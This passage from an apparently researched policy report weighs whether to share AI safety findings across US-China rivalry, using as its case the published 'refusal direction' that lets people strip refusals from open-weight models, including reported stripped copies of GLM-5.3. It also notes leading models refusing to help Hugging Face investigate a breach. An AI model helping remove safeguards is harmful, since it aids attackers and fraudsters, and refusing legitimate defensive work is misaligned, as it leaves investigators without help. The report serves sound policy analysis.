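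Tests of hacking ability show why evaluations are harder to share. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. Developers can also use a realistic test to train a model, because it consists of much the same tasks as cyber training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws by letting it practise such tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

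Publishing a paper gives the result to every rival at once, so it carries most of the same risks as cooperating with them, even though the researchers make no agreement with anyone.

### Locks for Soviet weapons

The best-known precedent for helping a rival with safety is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too, so both countries gained. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

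The United States did not share the locks with everyone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, attributes the success of sharing with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts on the two sides. A lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also worried that better control over its weapons might encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, and so increase the overall danger.

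The precedent supports sharing a repair more than it supports sharing a weakness. The United States gave away a lock, whereas Arditi and colleagues showed that a widely used safeguard is easy to remove. The two cases also differ in who has access to what is being protected. Soviet commanders wanted their locks to work and kept the weapons under guard, but the developer of an open-weight model gives copies to anyone who asks, including people who want to remove the refusals. A hosted model, whose developer keeps the weights, is a closer match for the Soviet case.

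The worry about Pakistan applies to AI as well. A developer that believed a shared defence had made its refusals tamper-proof might release the weights of a dangerous model it would otherwise have withheld. If the defence then failed, sharing it would have made things worse. This could easily happen, because several defences have done well in their inventors' tests but much worse in tests by other people.

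### Where interpretability fits

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate interpretability. Their closest discussion is under infrastructure, where they mention research software packages, citing one for studying the internals of open-weight models. They note that such software could also help developers improve capabilities, though it would probably add little to the many tools already available. A tool for studying a model's internals is different from a discovery about them, so we can infer little about the refusal direction from their infrastructure ratings.

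RAND discusses interpretability directly and is more wary of it. In a few cases, interpretability discoveries have inspired changes to the basic design of AI models that made them more efficient but no safer. Efficiency helps most where computing power is scarce, as it is for Chinese developers under American export controls on chips. The commentary therefore favors cooperation on less technical matters, such as managing risk and reporting incidents. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

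RAND accepts that China has excellent researchers who will soon discover the same things themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That argument has become stronger since January 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in cyber capability, so a few months is now roughly the whole lead.

But the objection also understates how much researchers elsewhere have gained from work done in China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, the source of the residual stream in which Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. The lab's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, whose Yi models were among the 13 in the refusal study. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Keeping interpretability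 findings out of China would mean breaking up a good deal of existing joint work and losing some of the ideas that come from China.

### The refusal direction under the four risks

Bucknall and colleagues never applied their four risks to a finding like the refusal direction, so the ratings that follow are this report's extension of their method.

Publishing the paper seems to pose minimal risk of advancing AI everywhere. The finding made no model more capable, and the paper contained no new design or training method that developers could use to build a more powerful one.

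The finding also seems to give a rival very little strategic help. A foreign army that wants a model without refusals can train its own or fine-tune somebody else's. The finding matters more to companies that release weights than to those that only host their models, because released models depend more on refusals. Chinese open-weight models are now among the strongest, so the finding probably weakens safeguards on Chinese models more than on the leading American ones, which is the reverse of what people usually fear from sharing research with China.

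Publishing the findings carried almost no risk of exposing secrets, because all 13 models were public and anyone could have recorded the same activations. But a company that published a detailed account of how refusal works in its proprietary model would reveal something about a safeguard that outsiders could not otherwise examine, and anyone who later stole the weights would have a head start on removing it.

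The remaining category is the opening for harm. Bucknall and colleagues have in mind a partner who misuses joint software or shared computers, but a published paper involves no partner. The danger comes from anybody who uses the paper on a model whose weights they can get, and most such people have no connection with a rival government. If the category is widened to include them, a rating of moderate seems fair, mainly because of the help that people without expertise eventually got.

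On three of the four risks, the refusal finding does about as well as the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. Discussing it with Alibaba would raise almost no concern, but anyone deciding whether to post it on a public forum would have to consider a group of people whom the four risks largely leave out.

### What each recipient could do with it

A rival developer controls its own training, so it can use the finding to test its model's refusals before release, train more robust ones, as Yu and colleagues did, and monitor conversations on its own servers. Research on all of these methods is as accessible to Alibaba as it is to Meta.

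A rival might not use the defences that others share. A developer wants to avoid scandal and trouble with its own government, but it also wants hobbyists and companies to adopt its models, and some of these users prefer models that are easy to alter. It would also be hard to persuade a company to adopt a defence that reduced accuracy, as TAR did, if its competitors had not adopted it.

If a state's hackers stole the weights of a closed American model, the model's filters and account checks would stay behind on the company's servers, and refusal would be one of the few safeguards left. The refusal direction might help the state remove it. But a government able to steal the weights and run a model of that size would almost certainly employ people who could remove refusal by fine-tuning, so the 2024 paper would save it a little time and money at most.

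Preventing the theft of model weights is far more useful. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights, including ways for inspectors to check a company's security without seeing the weights. Rivals would benefit from helping each other guard their models because criminals and third countries would find the models harder to steal, and everyone would be exposed to what thieves did with them. The partners would have to keep the standards general, because details of one company's security could help someone break into it.

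Someone who steals a model's weights might gain more from a published defence than from the published weakness, because the defence would show what the developer had done and what an attack has to overcome. The thief could also test attacks in private for as long as necessary. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, so a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it would not protect released weights for long.

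Published findings also reach everyone else, including hobbyists who want fewer refusals, fraudsters, students, security firms and the academics who later corrected the finding. These groups had the least access to the knowledge beforehand, so publication made the most difference to what they could do, both harmful and beneficial. A hobbyist with one graphics card probably gained more from the paper than the Chinese government did, so calling it a gift to China misstates its main effect.

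### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety. Meanwhile, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying its weights. The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese labs were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights.

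Z.ai's explanation was that the model had become better at hacking than the company had planned. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the document released with the weights on 28 August describes the cyber ability as emergent and says the gains were largest "further up the exploitation chain". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so "emergent" may seem a strange description. One possible reading is that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them.

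The company said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training is stored in the weights, and within days of the release people were sharing copies of the model with the refusals removed.

In its August announcement, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reported. So the company already understood the general weakness that Arditi and colleagues had described, and sending it the 2024 paper or a warning would have achieved nothing. It might have used a cheap and reliable way to make refusals hard to remove, if one had been available.

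The episode also shows that borders matter little to either harm or protection. Researchers working mostly in Europe and the United States described a method, and other people used a similar one to strip safeguards that a Beijing company had spent two weeks strengthening. A start-up was soon selling access to open-weight models without refusals. The victims of an altered GLM-5.3 could be anywhere, including in China, where hospitals and factories have unpatched software as they do elsewhere.

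Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, so fixing them would protect both American and Chinese users. Z.ai also offered to have a model scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers wanted it.

When Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is a single case, but it shows that refusals can obstruct defenders. A treaty that made every model refuse more reliably would also need to make models better at distinguishing investigators from attackers.

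### Refusals that a government requires

Whether stronger refusal makes a model safer depends on what the model refuses. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for this requirement. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is meant to refuse, some of which are political, and at most 5% of those it is meant to answer.

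The training methods are neutral. RAND points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model follow Communist Party ideology just as well as it can make one support freedom and equality. In refusal training, the developer supplies examples of requests to decline, and these can include a question about a massacre as easily as one about a bomb.

Political refusals may well depend on much the same direction as other refusals, since Zhao and colleagues found refusal directions fairly consistent across categories of risk, though Joad and colleagues found more variation. If so, removing the direction would weaken a model's political refusals as well as its refusals to help criminals, and a person running a private copy could get answers about subjects the developer had ruled out.

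A study of misuse would miss this benefit of the 2024 finding, but the benefit is limited. A model that stops refusing may repeat the official position instead, because training can also teach it what to say. And most people in China use hosted services, where the provider can filter questions and answers, as DeepSeek does.

Sharing a repair would have the opposite effect. If Chinese developers learned how to make refusals permanent, they could make the political ones permanent too. People in China might notice little difference, for the reasons just given. The effect could be bigger abroad, where companies and universities build on Chinese open-weight models and can currently train out behaviour they dislike. A newspaper in Nairobi, for example, might find that its assistant refused to discuss Taiwan and that its engineers could not change this.

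Data filtering raises the same problem, and its effects are more lasting. A government could ask for a model trained without any text about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and users would have to supply the history themselves. Filtering works best on specific facts found in a limited number of documents, so it would work about as well on a censored event as on a method for growing a virus.

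Any government, not only China's, can tell developers what their models may not discuss. Researchers who share a defence against the removal of refusals cannot choose which refusals it will protect. It could preserve this kind of censorship, but sharing it could still be worthwhile if it also keeps models from helping with biological weapons.

### Export rules, leaks and outside defenders

Law is one practical obstacle for researchers who want to tell a rival about a weakness without telling the whole world. American academics who work with foreign colleagues may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. Yet US export rules generally exempt research that anyone can read, and the results of basic research that researchers intend to publish. Arditi and colleagues could post their paper without asking for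 a licence, even though engineers at Alibaba would read it.

American export controls exempt published research, but not findings that researchers mean to keep private. Researchers may need a licence to send a private finding abroad, depending on its subject and the recipient. The Commerce Department lists foreign organisations to which Americans may send very little without a licence, and it added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. An American company might therefore need a licence to send Z.ai a confidential method for repairing a model's refusals, but could publish the same method without one.

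The exemption makes sense for ordinary science, where openness does far more good than harm. But when the finding is a weakness in safeguards, the exemption pushes researchers towards publication, which reaches the most people. A government that wanted staged disclosure across borders would have to make private disclosure at least as easy as publication. The US government has recently focused on hardware instead. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres.

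Private sharing can also fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had told four companies about the refusal direction, that each company told 20 employees, and that every one of these people had a 1% chance of leaking it within a year. If the leaks were independent, the chance that the secret lasted the year would be

$$0.99^{80} \approx 45\%$$

A leak would not necessarily bring the benefits of publication. The method might circulate among people who wanted it for their own purposes, while academics who could have built defences heard nothing, or only a rumour they could not cite or check.

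Outsiders have built important defences. ReFAT, the first defence to use the refusal direction, came from a group based largely at Meta, which would presumably have been among the companies told privately. But INSEP, the most promising one so far, came from JPMorgan Chase, which no one would have thought to include in a private circle of model developers in 2024. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built another. If the finding had been disclosed only privately, ReFAT might have appeared a little earlier, but INSEP might have appeared much later or not at all.

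### Sharing the finding, the repair or a warning

A researcher could give a rival the finding, a repair or a warning. The finding includes the method and the evidence for it. A repair is a way of training the next model so that the weakness matters less. From a warning, the rival learns only that the weakness exists, for example that developers should not count on refusals when they decide whether to release a model's weights. The table compares what each would probably do for different recipients. No study has compared them, so the table is a judgement based on the refusal case.

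| What researchers share | A rival developer | A state with stolen weights | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | Can test its models and work on a repair | Saves a little effort | Can remove refusals more easily, and can check the science |
| A repair | Can protect future models | Learns what it must defeat | Gets safer models if developers adopt it |
| A warning | Can reconsider a release, if convinced | Learns that a weakness exists | Gets a hint, but little evidence |

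The repair looks like the best choice, and it resembles the locks that the United States gave the Soviet Union. But a repair often reveals the weakness it fixes. Nobody could explain ReFAT to an engineer, for instance, without explaining the finding. Software security updates have the same problem.

Some repairs reveal less. A developer could train a model on the longer refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues used without knowing why they help, although a curious engineer would soon try to find out. Data filtering also reveals nothing about activations, but someone must decide which documents are dangerous, and a detailed list of them could also be a hazard.

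When Arditi's group first published in April 2024, nobody had a tested repair for this weakness, so the group's realistic choice was to publish the finding itself or only a warning. A warning would have been largely redundant after the fine-tuning papers, and it would have left out the striking demonstration and the explanation that the group added.

A warning would be more useful if nobody had suspected the weakness, provided the recipient believed it. Rivals have good reason to doubt such warnings. If Americans warned a Chinese company that its model was unsafe to release, the company might suspect an attempt to slow it down, and an American company would suspect the same of a Chinese warning. The sender could support the claim with results on the recipient's own model without revealing the method. Bucknall and colleagues describe research into verifiable audits, whose reported results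 others can confirm. If such methods become practical, a researcher might be able to prove that a safeguard fails without showing how to break it.

A more modest option would be a shared protocol. Developers in both countries could agree to test every strong open-weight model with its refusals removed and to base the release decision on the result. The necessary knowledge has been public since 2024, so the agreement would reveal nothing new. It would fall into the area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky, and it would address Arditi and colleagues' policy concern that people might trust refusals too much when they release a model. It would not help if a company released a model despite a bad test result.

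### What the United States and China have agreed

Scientists from rival countries have agreed on general research priorities. A 2025 conference in Singapore produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the work of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. According to BABL AI's *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, the consensus identifies areas of "mutual interest" in which competing companies and nations might cooperate, including shared risk thresholds and evaluation methods. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, welcomed the consensus as evidence of a shared commitment. Singapore's AI safety institute has since published a 2026 edition.

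The physicist Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that AI companies had sent people to Singapore to share their safety concerns, and that "they don't have to share their secret sauce". This is a sensible rule for protecting trade secrets, but it would have given no reason to withhold the refusal finding, which contained no company's trade secrets and still helped people remove safeguards.

Governments have moved more slowly and in vaguer terms. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

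*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Testing procedures are fairly safe to share, but the tests themselves are less so, especially tests of hacking ability, because a good one can help train a model to hack better.

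Both governments also have reasons to hold back. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks was for American labs to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

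A lead would help American defenders find and fix flaws before others exploit them. But it would not stop people, including those with no connection to China, from downloading a Chinese model with its safeguards removed. The two governments' interests are closer on this threat than Bessent's remark implies, because neither gains when a criminal gang uses such a model against its companies.

The new channel could in principle carry warnings about weaknesses as well as accidents, but public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A research result may not count as an "incident", since nothing has gone wrong when a scientist finds a flaw. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident among the things that rivals could usefully work out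 together. If that definition covered newly discovered ways of defeating safeguards, governments could use the channel to pass on such a finding before it became public, a route that the researchers who found the refusal direction in 2024 did not have.
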